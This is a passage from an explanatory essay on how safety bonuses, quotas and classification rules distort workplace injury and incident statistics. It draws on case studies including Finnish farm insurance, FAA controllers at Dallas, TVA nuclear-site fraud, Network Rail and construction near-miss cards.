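Suppose a company has 100 minor injuries and 10 severe ones in a year, and workers report 60% of the minor injuries and all of the severe ones. The company then introduces a bonus. The next year both kinds of injury fall by 20%, but workers now report only 45% of the minor ones. Recorded minor injuries fall by 40%, from 60 to 36, while recorded severe injuries fall by 20%, from 10 to 8.

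An analyst who has only the records can work back to the change in reporting:

reporting share after ÷ reporting share before = (minor after ÷ minor before) ÷ (severe after ÷ severe before)

Here that is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, which matches the drop from 60% to 45%.

The formula assumes that workers report every severe injury and that prevention reduces minor and severe injuries by the same proportion. The second assumption often fails. Gloves prevent cuts but don't protect a worker who falls off a roof, so if a company hands out gloves, minor injuries fall, severe ones stay the same, and the formula counts all the prevented injuries as unreported. The formula can also miss real underreporting. A new guard on a press might prevent amputations but few bruises. If workers also began to hide minor injuries, severe injuries could fall as fast as recorded minor ones.

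When the count falls along with a measure that is hard to hide, such as deaths, large-scale concealment is unlikely to be the main reason. According to *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia*, the state's rate of compensation claims fell by 59% between 2000 and 2014, and the number of deaths at work fell by 79%. The figure for deaths depends heavily on the first and last years, since the state averaged only about 17 deaths a year, but such a large fall would be unlikely if work had not become safer. The median cost of a claim also rose by 67% over the period. Inflation would account for part of that rise, and some of the rest could be because workers stopped claiming for small injuries.

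### A discount for Finnish farmers

Rautiainen, Ledolter and colleagues (2005) applied the anchor test to farmers across Finland in *Effects of Premium Discount on Workers’ Compensation Claims in Agriculture in Finland*. Accident insurance is compulsory for these farmers. From July 1997, a farmer who went a year without a compensated claim got 10% off the premium, and each further year without one added another 10%, up to 50%. A claim cut the discount by 10 percentage points.

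Rautiainen and colleagues grouped 132,134 claims from 1990 to 2003 by how many days the injury had disabled the farmer. They expected farmers to report nearly all severe injuries but not all minor ones, so a fall at every level of severity would suggest that farming had become safer, while a fall in minor claims alone would suggest underreporting. They estimated the change in the monthly claim rate with a model that accounted for seasons, the similarity between one month's rate and the last, and three earlier policy changes.

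| Days of disability | Claims, 1990–2003 | Change in claim rate after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,296 | −16.3% |
| 1–6 | 17,043 | −14.1% |
| 7–13 | 36,735 | −19.5% |
| 14–29 | 32,436 | −8.4% |
| 30–89 | 23,542 | +0.1% |
| 90–364 | 6,738 | −11.7% |
| 365 or more | 1,344 | +17.9% |
| All claims | 132,134 | −10.2% |

Rautiainen and colleagues report that claims fell significantly in the four least severe groups and did not change significantly in the other three. Adding their estimates together gives a drop of about 15% in claims for less than 30 days of disability and about 2% in claims for 30 days or more. By the formula above, the share of less severe injuries that farmers reported would have dropped by about 13%.

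But underreporting doesn't explain some of the details well. A farmer who lost the discount because of a claim would lose 10% of the premium each year for about five years, or roughly half of one year's premium in total. That was between 0.4% and 0.65% of annual income. Even a three-day disability paid 0.83% of annual income, so a farmer who didn't report it lost money. A 14-day disability paid 3.9%, at least six times what the discount was worth, yet claims for 14 to 29 days also seem to have fallen. Claims for injuries with no lost time, which farmers had the most reason to hide, did not fall the most.

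Rautiainen and colleagues conclude that the discount probably caused some underreporting and prevented some injuries. They also suggest that farmers may have overestimated the discount because they were used to car insurance, where a similar discount is worth more. If so, some farmers could have lost money by hiding injuries.

The evidence that severe injuries stayed the same is weaker than the table suggests. Claims for 90 to 364 days fell by 11.7%, more than the fall for 14 to 29 days that Rautiainen and colleagues count as significant, but the larger fall was not significant because there were fewer such claims. Its 95% interval, calculated from their published results, runs from a 31% fall to an 8% rise, so these severe injuries could have fallen as much as minor ones. The 8.4% and 10.2% falls pass the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that claims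 rose.

Prevention may also have worked better on minor injuries. In the Finnish records, claims for short disabilities peaked in summer, while claims for long disabilities varied little with the season. Cuts and sprains therefore seem to have partly different causes from broken bones, and extra care at harvest time would have prevented mostly cuts and sprains.

The study had no comparison group of farmers without a discount, so something else that happened around 1997 could have contributed. The farmers were also self-employed, with no foreman to fear and no colleagues who might lose a prize if they reported, so an employer's bonus could well lead to more concealment than this discount did.

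### A bonus for Swedish drivers

*Road safety improvement in large companies. An experimental comparison of different measures* (1996) describes an experiment with five groups of about 900 drivers each at Televerket, the Swedish telephone company. One group received driver training, one held discussions about safety, one saw a publicity campaign and one could earn bonuses for driving without accidents. The fifth, the comparison group, carried on as before. The study then compared the company's accidents with the distance driven over the following two years.

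Gregersen (1999) reports in *Company car drivers* that accident rates fell by 55.8% in the discussion group, 39.7% in the training group and 23.5% in the bonus group, with no significant change in the campaign and comparison groups. The 1996 paper, however, lists only discussions and training as having reduced accidents relative to the comparison group. Both accounts can be right, because a group's accident rate can fall significantly from its own earlier level without differing significantly from another group's rate, which also varies by chance. The bonus may have prevented accidents, but the case for it is clearly weaker than for the discussions, which seem to have had more than twice the effect and gave nobody a financial reason to hide minor damage.

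Accident costs fell in all four groups that received a safety measure and did not fall in the comparison group. Costs are a rough check on the accident counts because most of the money goes on serious crashes, which are hard to hide because they involve damaged vehicles, other drivers and insurers. If the drivers with bonuses had only stopped reporting scratches, costs should have fallen by much less than the number of accidents. But costs also fell in the campaign group, where the accident rate did not change significantly. Either the campaign made accidents less serious, or a few expensive crashes can shift a group's costs a great deal.

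The Finnish and Swedish studies are most of the evidence on whether such rewards prevent accidents. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), Dyreborg, Lipscomb (who also led the survey of union carpenters) and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of ways to prevent accidents, from a literature search that ended in July 2015. They found limited evidence, all of it from these two studies, that economic incentives of this kind have a little to moderate effect. They found much better evidence for engineering controls, such as machine guards, especially those that work without anyone having to decide to use them.

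Farmers and drivers also control many of their own hazards. A farmer can repair a tractor's guard and a driver can slow down, but a labourer on a building site often can't do much about the scaffolding. So the Finnish and Swedish results are probably more favourable to bonuses than results from a typical crew would be. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a typical crew.

### Airlines with more incidents and fewer deaths

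If small events and disasters had the same causes and everyone reported them equally, organisations with more small events should have more disasters. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang looked for this pattern among major American airlines in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured each airline's risk as the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it:

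$$Q = \frac{V}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of flights. $V$ is the sum of the proportions of passengers killed on each flight, so a crash that kills every passenger counts as 1 and one that kills a fifth of them counts as 0.2.

For January 1990 to March 1996, Barnett and Wang calculated the correlation between this risk and each airline's rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures. Correlations range from −1, when one measure always falls as the other rises, to 1, when the two always rise together.

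| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, slightly lower death rates. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major American airlines doubled, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

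If safe airlines encourage their staff to report more, that may explain some of the change over time, but it fits the correlations poorly. An airline can leave out a minor incident far more easily than an accident that seriously injures somebody or badly damages an aircraft. Differences in willingness to report should therefore have distorted the incident figures most, yet the correlation is closest to zero for incidents.

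The way the events are sorted may matter more. Suppose two similar aircraft catch fire on landing, and one airline gets everybody out while the other loses half its passengers. The first airline's non-fatal total rises by one serious accident, and the second airline's $V$ rises by 0.5. An airline that keeps more people alive in crashes can therefore have more non-fatal accidents and fewer deaths. This effect would be strongest for serious accidents, where the correlations are also strongest. Fire-resistant cabin materials, which save lives without preventing accidents, would have the same effect over time.

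Airlines also face different hazards. Barnett and Wang found that the risk on domestic flights in developing countries was about 16 times as high as on domestic flights in richer ones. But on routes between the two groups of countries, airlines from both had the same risk, about 1 in 600,000 per flight. The route seemed to matter more than the airline. An airline that often flies through rough weather, for instance, could record many turbulence injuries without being more likely to lose an aircraft.

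Chance is probably the best explanation for the negative correlations. A correlation of −0.34 would need data from about 34 airlines to pass the usual test of significance, and America had far fewer airlines of this size. The death rates were also very unstable. Between 1987 and 1996, the country's long-established national airlines had 15 fatal accidents in total. USAir's death rate was about five times that of the others, but in the previous decade it had been about five times lower. Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all these airlines were equally safe, there was an 11% chance that one of them would have as large a share of the losses as USAir had.

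If the differences in death rates were mostly luck, even an incident count that was a good guide to the real risk could not have matched them. Barnett and Wang conclude that data on non-fatal events do not help to measure current safety, though they think airlines should investigate every such event to prevent the next one. Their results show that an airline's incident rate was useless for predicting its record of deaths in those years. The results are too noisy to show that incident rates and deaths are unrelated, and they do not show that having fewer incidents makes flying more dangerous.

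### What the injury rate missed at Texas City

A count can also be a poor guide to the risk of disaster even when everybody reports honestly. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) recounts that bonuses at BP's Texas City refinery, where a 2005 explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, depended on the rate of injury and illness. Such a rate goes up when a worker slips on a staircase or burns a hand, but not when an alarm fails or a tank overflows, unless somebody is hurt.

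The Texas City explosion began when operators overfilled a distillation tower during a restart, and flammable liquid escaped and ignited. Any earlier trouble with the same equipment that hurt nobody would not have shown up in the injury rate, so a bonus based on that rate gave managers no extra reason to fix it. The independent panel that investigated BP's American refineries concluded that the company had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

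The workers' fear of reprisals may also have kept some hazards hidden, but even if every worker had reported every sprain, BP would have learned little about the tower from its injury rate. The case is therefore better evidence that BP relied on the wrong measure than that its bonuses distorted the injury rate. For the same reason, an anchor has to match the hazard. Amputations are a reasonable check on reports of hand injuries, but a refinery could go years without an amputation while the risk of an explosion grew.

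### How chance hides a change in risk

Even with a suitable anchor, a single company can seldom tell whether its risk has changed. Suppose a company expects four severe injuries a year and they occur independently. The probability of having two or fewer in a year is

$$P(X \le 2) = e^{-4}\left(1 + 4 + \frac{4^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.24$$

So in about one year in four, the company will appear to have at least halved its severe injuries even though the risk has not changed. If a bonus did halve the risk, the company would still have three or more severe injuries in about one year in three, and might conclude that the bonus had failed.

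Smaller improvements are harder still to detect. Suppose the bonus reduces severe injuries by 15%, from an average of 4 a year to 3.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level, the company would need about 160 years of records from before the bonus and 160 from after it. An insurer with data from 160 similar companies would need only a year of records from each company before the bonus and a year after. When a single company finds that minor injuries have fallen and severe ones have not, the severe injury count therefore tells it very little about whether the risk of severe injury has changed.

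Recordable injuries are more common, but most companies still have too few to estimate their underlying rate precisely. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which American companies use to compare contractors and judge managers. TRIR is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly per 100 full-time workers per year. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but the 95% interval for its underlying rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. With five injuries in a million hours, the rate is the same and the interval is still 0.43 to 2.34. Many companies report the rate to two decimal places, but to estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way, a company would need about 300 million hours, a year's work for 150,000 people.

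Hallowell and colleagues also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They fitted models to each company's past injury rates and tested how well the models predicted later ones. The best model succeeded in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they concluded that the rate is 96% to 98% random. A company's past rate is therefore almost no help in predicting its next one, at least until it has about 100 months of data, and someone who hires a contractor because of last year's low rate may be relying on chance. This does not mean that injuries have no causes or cannot be prevented.

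They found no association between the recordable rate and deaths, and infer that deaths happen for different reasons. That inference is too strong, because deaths are much rarer than recordable injuries, and with only ten companies a real association could easily have gone undetected, as it could have among the airlines. The reported size of the dataset, 3.26 trillion hours of work, is also doubtful, since it would require each company to have employed about 11 million people full-time for 15 years. The interval calculations do not depend on that figure, and they show that most year-to-year changes in a company's rate mean little.

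Random variation can also make a useless bonus look effective. Managers are most likely to introduce a bonus after a bad year, which is usually due partly to bad luck, so the next year will tend to be better whatever they do. This was less of a problem for the Finnish study, which covered seven and a half years before the discount and six and a half after it, than it is for a company that compares one year with the next.

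Because injury counts vary by chance, workers can do everything right and still lose a bonus. Suppose a crew averages two recordable injuries a year and gets a bonus if it has no more than two. It has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit. Once a third injury has happened, being careful can't save the bonus, but the crew may still be able to persuade someone to classify the injury as first aid, which isn't recordable.

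## How do events get relabelled so that they no longer count?

When a crew persuades a clerk to call an injury first aid, the injury no longer counts, but it isn't hidden. The worker, the foreman and the nurse all know what happened, and there is probably a file on it. In the identity introduced earlier, the reporting share stays at 100% while the share classified as countable falls.

Every count has boundaries where events can be relabelled. Under US rules, closing a cut with adhesive strips is first aid, but stitching the same cut makes it a recordable injury. A sprained ankle may count as a week of lost time, or as none if the employer finds the worker a desk job for the week. Companies that test driverless cars have some discretion over which handovers to a human driver count as "disengagements". Most of these boundaries are reasonable, and many cases near them are hard to classify, so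 relabelling an event is easier to defend than not reporting it.

### Controllers' errors at Dallas–Fort Worth

American controllers who guide aircraft into and out of an airport must generally keep them at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If a controller lets the gap fall below 90% of the minimum, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts it as an operational error. If an aircraft enters another controller's airspace without proper coordination, the FAA counts it as an operational deviation. If a pilot breaks a rule, the event is a pilot deviation, which doesn't add to the controllers' total. Managers can also close a case as a "non-event", meaning that the aircraft stayed far enough apart.

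The US transport department's inspector general found that managers at the Dallas–Fort Worth radar facility had misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007 (Scovel, 2008, *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*). The managers recorded 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events, when 52 were operational errors and 10 were operational deviations. Fifteen of the errors fell into the FAA's two most serious categories.

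One method was to choose which radar data to use. The facility had three sensors, whose readings for the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. Managers often ignored the sensor that fed the controller's screen and used one that showed an adequate gap. Two aircraft 800 feet apart on the screen could be 1,100 feet apart on another sensor, which would turn an operational error into a non-event. In other cases, managers closed the file on the grounds that the controller and the pilots had coordinated before the aircraft came too close, although the recordings showed that they had done so only afterwards.

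Scovel could not establish a motive. Two managers said they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller, who might otherwise face retraining or removal from duty. Pay is an unlikely motive. Raises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 national targets, only one of which concerned operational errors, and the facility was one of more than 125 of its kind. But the count did affect the facility's reputation. In August 2007 the facility won a regional award based partly on its number of operational errors. Superiors who wanted a low count also assessed the performance of the quality assurance managers, who helped classify each event.

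Scovel's case for intent rests partly on a comparison with similar facilities. Between March and July 2007, 8 of the Dallas facility's 32 pilot deviations (25%) should have been classified as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) elsewhere. If the Dallas managers had made mistakes at the national rate, the chance of eight or more would have been less than one in 500,000. Bad luck therefore can't explain the difference, but incompetence could. The rate elsewhere may also be understated, because investigators checked the recordings for only a sample of those cases. Better evidence of intent is that the managers ignored the FAA's regional safety investigators, who had told them that some of the Dallas cases were obvious operational errors.

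Whistleblowers revealed the misclassification. The main one was Anne Whiteman, a senior supervisor in the airport's control tower. She and a confidential source identified 12 events, all of which proved to be misclassified, and investigators found the other 50.

This was the second such inquiry at the facility. Scovel's predecessor, Mead (2005), had examined an earlier practice there in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*. From 1996, supervisors had relied on controllers' word about whether they had made an error, instead of replaying the radar and voice recordings. After Mead's investigation, the facility's manager ordered staff to replay the recordings for every suspected error. Staff did so, which raised the share of events that were reported, but managers then misclassified what the replays showed, so the share classified as controller errors fell.

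The FAA had promised two years of unannounced visits but made its last one in June 2005. After that, its officials sampled radar data from their offices in Washington and Boston and asked the facility to assess itself. The facility reported that it was "100% compliant" in all but wording, and nobody checked whether this was true.

Some events were missing from every count. If the pilot's airline belonged to a voluntary reporting scheme, the case went to a panel that could clear the pilot. The panel then closed the case without sending it back to Dallas, so the records listed nobody as at fault for two aircraft coming too close. At least three other pilots received letters of warning or correction. The FAA later moved the facility's two top managers and, as The Washington Times (2008) reported, introduced a procedure that let controllers report their own mistakes without penalty.

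### Injuries at three nuclear sites

Stone & Webster Construction, a subsidiary of the Shaw Group, did maintenance and building work at three of the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear sites. The Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, paid the contractor safety bonuses based on its injury rates. The contractor's safety manager, Walter Cardin, supplied false rates, and the contractor collected more than $2.5 million in bonuses as a result. Cardin received a 78-month prison sentence for major fraud, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013).

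Jurors heard evidence of more than 80 injuries that Cardin had not properly recorded between 2004 and 2006. Claims Journal's *Jail for TVA Safety Manager for Lying About Injuries* (2013) lists broken bones, torn ligaments, hernias and lacerations among them. People could dispute whether a torn ligament caused lost time, but nobody could honestly classify a broken bone as a first-aid case. World Nuclear News' *Jail sentence for falsification* reports that Cardin understated both the number and severity of the injuries.

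Cardin told the court that he had not misclassified injuries on purpose, but the medical records contradicted him. OHS Insider's *US safety manager gets 78 months jail for fraudulent injury records* reports that the judge gave him a longer sentence for lying about it. Some workers testified that the fraud had denied or delayed proper treatment. Classifying injuries by the treatment given makes this harm more likely, because a manager who wants an injury to remain a first-aid case has a reason to keep the worker away from a doctor.

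The bonuses averaged about $31,000 for each of the 80 injuries, compared with the $100 that a worker might lose by reporting one. If the bonus depended on staying below a limit, a single injury could have cost the company far more than that average.

Under a civil agreement, the contractor later repaid about $6.2 million. A company that weighed only the bonuses against this repayment would still expect to profit from cheating if it thought its chance of being caught was below about 40%. This calculation leaves out legal fees, lost business and the prison sentence, though Cardin served the sentence and the company received the bonuses. The TVA Office of Inspector General (2013) had investigated the case for six years.

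### Network Rail's missing lost-time injuries

In April 2010 the rail regulator questioned the injury figures of Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks. Employers had to report major injuries, such as most fractures, and lost-time injuries, which kept someone from the full range of their normal duties for more than three consecutive days. Network Rail and its contractors had recorded about three lost-time injuries for every major one in 2005, but only about one by early 2010.

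RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, examined why in its *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011). RIDDOR is the set of British regulations on reporting injuries. The review used major injuries much like an anchor outcome. The table gives the number of lost-time injuries per major injury after Network Rail corrected its files.

| Period | Maintenance (mostly own staff) | Infrastructure Projects (mostly contractors) |
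|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Second half of 2010, after Network Rail explained the rules again | 2.9 | 2.5 |

RSSB judged that 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries per major injury was normal for such work. On that basis, the two divisions had failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries in five years, or 37% to 42% of the total. Using the ratio recorded by British construction companies, about two to one, would roughly halve that estimate, although those companies probably underreport too. The contractors' figure quadrupled within months of a reminder about the rules. This rebound is more convincing evidence than any borrowed ratio, because it is hard to explain by a change in the work.

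Network Rail searched five years of files and found a net total of only 76 further lost-time injuries. It said that many records lacked the necessary details and that it could no longer follow up with the people involved. Most of the 500 to 600 are therefore inferred from the ratio rather than identified as individual cases.

The corrections suggest that the company went from overcounting lost-time injuries to undercounting them. The search removed 23 from the company's internal reports for 2005/06, but added 37 for 2008/09 and 43 for 2009/10. Honest mistakes about a confusing rule should go in both directions, so a growing tendency to undercount points to pressure on the people classifying injuries, or to a fault in the procedure.

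A fault in Network Rail's recording system left some reportable injuries uncounted. The accident form asked how many days the worker had lost, and the database marked the injury as reportable only if the answer was more than three. Someone who came back the next morning to light duties had lost no days, so the injury was left out without anyone having to lie, even if the worker couldn't lift anything for a month. Network Rail had also been encouraging early returns to work, which can be good for the injured person but meant that more injuries were missed this way. Separately, managers mistakenly left out back and knee injuries to workers who had a history of such trouble, although the rules required a report if an accident at work had set it off again.

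Figures from before and after the reminder suggest how much classification mattered. Over 24 weeks in 2009, staff and contractors recorded 835 minor injuries, of which 32 were classed as reportable lost-time injuries. Over the same weeks in 2010, they recorded 801, of which 82 were reportable. The total fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if workers had previously been hiding their injuries altogether.

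However, RSSB concluded from its interviews that most of the underreporting was deliberate, by people who feared the consequences of reporting or whose managers discouraged it. The two findings are compatible if workers reported their injuries but hid how long the effects lasted. For example, a track worker could report a twisted knee and then claim to be fit for normal duties.

The pressure differed between the two divisions. In Maintenance, managers competed in a safety league table from October 2007, and those in the bottom ten had to explain themselves to a director. A unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury. Under the 2009/10 rules, an average unit of 430 staff lost another 4,300 points if the injury also meant losing its certificate for 365 days without a reportable accident. But staff overestimated how much injuries affected the table. When Network Rail recalculated that year's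 results without the injury measures, no unit moved more than nine places.

The league table can't explain most of the missing injuries. RSSB estimated that about 480 of them were in Infrastructure Projects, where the table did not apply to most of the workforce and the ratio was already low two years before the table started. Contractors there could lose work over safety. Network Rail compared their injury rates when it assessed them, and in 2006 it had suspended one contractor, Carillion, from bidding because of poor safety performance. According to SHP, contractors and workers strongly believed that reporting a lost-time injury would make them less likely to get work. RSSB found only an indirect link between injury rates and Network Rail managers' bonuses, and doubted that it had much effect.

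The directors had an innocent explanation for the falling rate. They had issued better gloves and banned Stanley knives for stripping cables, which should prevent more minor injuries than major ones. The regulator had mentioned the changing ratio in its papers for two earlier years but had not asked for action, and nobody at Network Rail was monitoring it.

### The 72-hour boundary at nuclear reactors

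Operators of American nuclear plants report performance indicators every quarter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects plants to verify the figures. One indicator is the number of unplanned power changes. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) defines these as changes that exceed 20% of full power and begin less than 72 hours after the operator discovers an abnormal condition. Emergency shutdowns (scrams) have a separate indicator. If a plant has more than six unplanned changes per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running, its rating drops from green to white and the NRC may increase its oversight.

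Suppose an operator finds a faulty pump at noon on Monday. A 30% power cut at 9 a.m. on Thursday, 69 hours later, would count, but the same cut at 1 p.m., after 73 hours, would not. A 19% cut would not count at any time. All of these choices are legal, and the quarterly report would be accurate in each case.

A delay can be sensible, since the operator may need three days to plan the repair and find the parts. It becomes dangerous if the fault gets worse while the operator waits only to protect the rating. For some faults, the operator can't delay because the plant's operating rules require a shutdown within a short time.

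Whether operators wait for this reason is unknown. The NRC's entry for the indicator doesn't mention such delays or any concern about them. It describes the count as a possible early sign of riskier events that is "not itself risk-significant". The only major change it lists is the lowering of the threshold from eight to six in March 2000. The claim that the 72-hour boundary leads to delay is therefore an inference from the rule. Researchers could test it by plotting the time between each discovery and the power reduction that followed. If operators were waiting, unusually few reductions would occur just before 72 hours and unusually many just after.

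The NRC recorded a similar worry from some industry representatives, who said that counting manual scrams could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) announced a six-month trial of alternative measures intended to limit unintended consequences. After the trial, the NRC kept manual scrams in the count because the replacement would probably have missed some of the events the agency wanted to know about. The NRC's account cites no case of an operator hesitating.

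Operators also ask the NRC for rulings on borderline events. In one case, a plant's control system responded to a disturbance by inserting the control rods until the reactor shut down. The NRC ruled that this did not count as a scram, because the definition requires a "rapid" insertion and the rods had moved at their normal speed. In another case, the NRC considered whether a power cut counted when it interrupted a planned adjustment that the plant still completed on time (NRC, 2013). Such requests can lower the count, but the regulator decides them, whereas the managers at Dallas classified doubtful cases among themselves.

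The NRC accepted one way for plants to deliberately improve an indicator. Plants report how often staff make the right decisions in emergency drills, and a plant with a poor score can raise it by holding more drills. Some NRC staff thought this would make the figure less meaningful, but the agency eventually decided it was an advantage because it wanted the extra practice. By contrast, delaying a cut in reactor power improves an indicator without necessarily making the reactor safer.

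The power-change indicator looked promising when the NRC chose it because, in a test on 17 reactors, it was one of the two indicators that agreed best with the agency's earlier judgements of how well each reactor was run. But the test used records from before a plant could lose a green rating by changing power an hour too soon. By Goodhart's reasoning, the agreement may have weakened since then.

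### Fraud, pressure and legal avoidance

Only the TVA case produced a fraud conviction. In Dallas, Scovel found compelling evidence that managers had intentionally misclassified events, but he identified no financial gain and recommended administrative action against seven managers. At Network Rail, some people broke the rules on purpose, others misunderstood them, and a badly designed form left out injuries that people had described truthfully. RSSB found no instruction from senior managers to misreport. Reactor operators who wait for 72 hours to pass are obeying a rule that can reward the wrong decision.

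An auditor with the original evidence could detect much of this relabelling. Radar recordings contradicted the Dallas classifications, and medical records contradicted Cardin. But Network Rail's files often contained too little evidence to settle individual cases. An auditor would find a correct report at a reactor that cut power after 73 hours.

The relabelled events included broken bones at the TVA sites and 15 serious losses of separation at Dallas. Network Rail's internal reports had also missed 75 major injuries in five years, about 14% of the total, mostly through misclassification and poor checking between databases. Major injury counts were therefore a less reliable benchmark than they seemed, and deaths would have been too rare to use instead.

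These cases cannot show how common relabelling is. They came to light because an insider complained, investigators spent six years on a fraud, or a regulator noticed a large change in a ratio. A company that had always classified 10% of its injuries too leniently would show no such change, and its staff might consider the practice normal.

Scovel's figure of 14 misclassified cases among 533 is the closest available estimate of a background rate. It was low enough to suggest that Dallas was exceptional, but all 533 cases were pilot deviations. If managers elsewhere had dismissed operational errors as non-events, as those at Dallas did 23 times, Scovel's comparison would have missed them. Congressional leaders were concerned about other facilities and requested a wider audit, DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009).

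## What happens when workers must file a set number of near-miss reports?

A worker who must file a near-miss report every week may have to look for something to report after a quiet week. The worker needs to keep the count up, whereas relabelling an injury as first aid helps only people who want a low count.

### Why employers ask for more reports

Injury rates are slow to show a change in risk, and rewards for low rates may discourage workers from reporting injuries, so many employers also ask for near-miss reports. Managers can act on these before anybody gets hurt. Safety managers call such early warnings leading indicators, while injuries and deaths are lagging indicators. The Construction Industry Institute's *Using Near Miss Reporting to Enhance Safety Performance* describes members' interest in leading indicators as an additional way to assess workers' safety performance. Once managers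 assess people by their reports, they can easily start setting targets for how many to file.

Oswald, Sherratt and Smith (2018) report in *Problems with safety observation reporting* that quotas for near-miss reports are common in British construction and that companies sometimes treat the total as a key performance indicator. Many managers still believe in Heinrich's triangle, which puts near misses at the bottom and accidents at the top, so they expect each near miss they find to help prevent an accident.

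Suppose each of 50 workers must file one report a week but notices only about one real near miss a month. Over a year of 48 working weeks, they must file 2,400 reports but have only about 600 near misses to describe. They have to fill the other roughly 1,800 reports with minor hazards such as trailing cables, hazards that somebody has already reported, or invented incidents. If everybody files exactly the quota, the total will still be 2,400 the following year even if the number of near misses halves or doubles, so the count no longer depends on the risk.

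A quota could still make the site safer if it leads workers to notice and report hazards they would otherwise have walked past, and if someone then uses the reports to remove those hazards.

### Observation cards on a British construction project

Oswald spent three years as a researcher in the safety team of a British civil engineering project worth more than £500 million. The site had about 700 workers on average and 1,200 at its peak. He walked the site with safety advisers, attended their meetings, talked to workers and studied the database of reports.

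Anyone on the project, from a security guard to the client, could report a hazard online or on a card. They ticked a box for an unsafe act, an unsafe condition or good practice, chose one of 27 categories, such as work at height or lighting, and described what they had seen and done. The project gave them no training in what to report. The safety team checked each card and could change its category or reject it. The team entered the accepted cards in the database, and every two weeks it sent senior managers a report with charts of the most common categories.

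Around March 2013 the client took an interest in the cards, managers began to compare sections of the project, and section heads set informal weekly targets, though the project never set an official quota. The number of cards jumped. From then until July 2014, the project collected 3,956 cards, of which 2,128 described unsafe conditions, 697 unsafe acts and 1,131 good practice.

That is only about four cards per worker per year, yet one worker complained of "too much pressure on us to do them" and said that some managers used the numbers as a league table. The pressure was probably uneven, since a safety adviser noticed that more of the cards came from managers than from workers on the site.

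The safety team learned little from the extra cards. The most common categories were access routes, housekeeping, protective equipment, work at height and traffic, and one member said the team could have predicted them from the first day. A missing hard hat is easier to notice in passing than a supervisor's schedule that leaves too little time to work safely. Three-quarters of the cards about hazards described unsafe conditions rather than unsafe acts. This may be because an unsafe act is over in seconds, while a blocked walkway will still be there when a worker needs something to report.

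Advisers considered some cards worthless and suspected that managers were just trying to raise the number of cards, but the team still had to process every card, correct its category, follow up with managers who had not dealt with the problem and reply to whoever had reported it. This became a full-time job, and one adviser thought the colleague who did it would have been more useful out on the site. Another worried that if an accident happened, the regulator could use the many repeated reports as evidence against the team.

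Workers could also write a card instead of dealing with the hazard. If a worker sees somebody on a high pier without a harness, the useful response is to stop them at once. One worker said the cards gave people an excuse not to intervene, because they thought writing something down was safety.

Some people used the cards to attack one another. About 260 of the reports of unsafe acts (37%) identified somebody by name, employer or vehicle registration. Several targeted people with authority over safety, including a safety representative who had parked in a traffic lane. The number of cards therefore partly reflected how well the contractors were getting on.

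Workers were also afraid to give critical cards to their supervisors, who collected the cards at first. Worker safety representatives claimed that supervisors threw the most negative ones away, and one said he had repeatedly looked for his own reports in the summaries and not found them. This does not prove censorship, since the safety team could reject a card for legitimate reasons and the summaries covered a great many reports. If the claim was true, though, managers were increasing the count while discarding the reports they most needed to read. The safety team later put up a locked box for anonymous cards.

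Oswald and colleagues did not compare the cards with the site's accident record or try to count invented ones, so they cannot say whether the targets made the site safer or more dangerous. Some of the problems may also have come from poor design. In a structured observation programme, trained observers look for a short list of specific behaviours and calculate a score:

percent safe = safe observations ÷ all observations × 100

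An observer who makes twice as many observations will get roughly the same score unless people's behaviour changes, but an observer under pressure can improve the score by ticking "safe" too often. The construction project had no total number of observations to divide by, because nobody recorded how often people had looked at a walkway and found it clear. Oswald and colleagues cite several studies in which structured programmes reduced accidents, but say there is little firm evidence of success on large British construction sites.

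### Fake entries at Transocean

Some evidence suggests that workers invent entries, although it doesn't come from a study of quotas. Transocean's drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. About a month earlier, according to Energy Voice, Transocean had commissioned Lloyd's Register, a risk-management company, to examine its safety culture after a series of serious accidents and near misses. The review covered that rig, three others and Transocean's headquarters in Houston.

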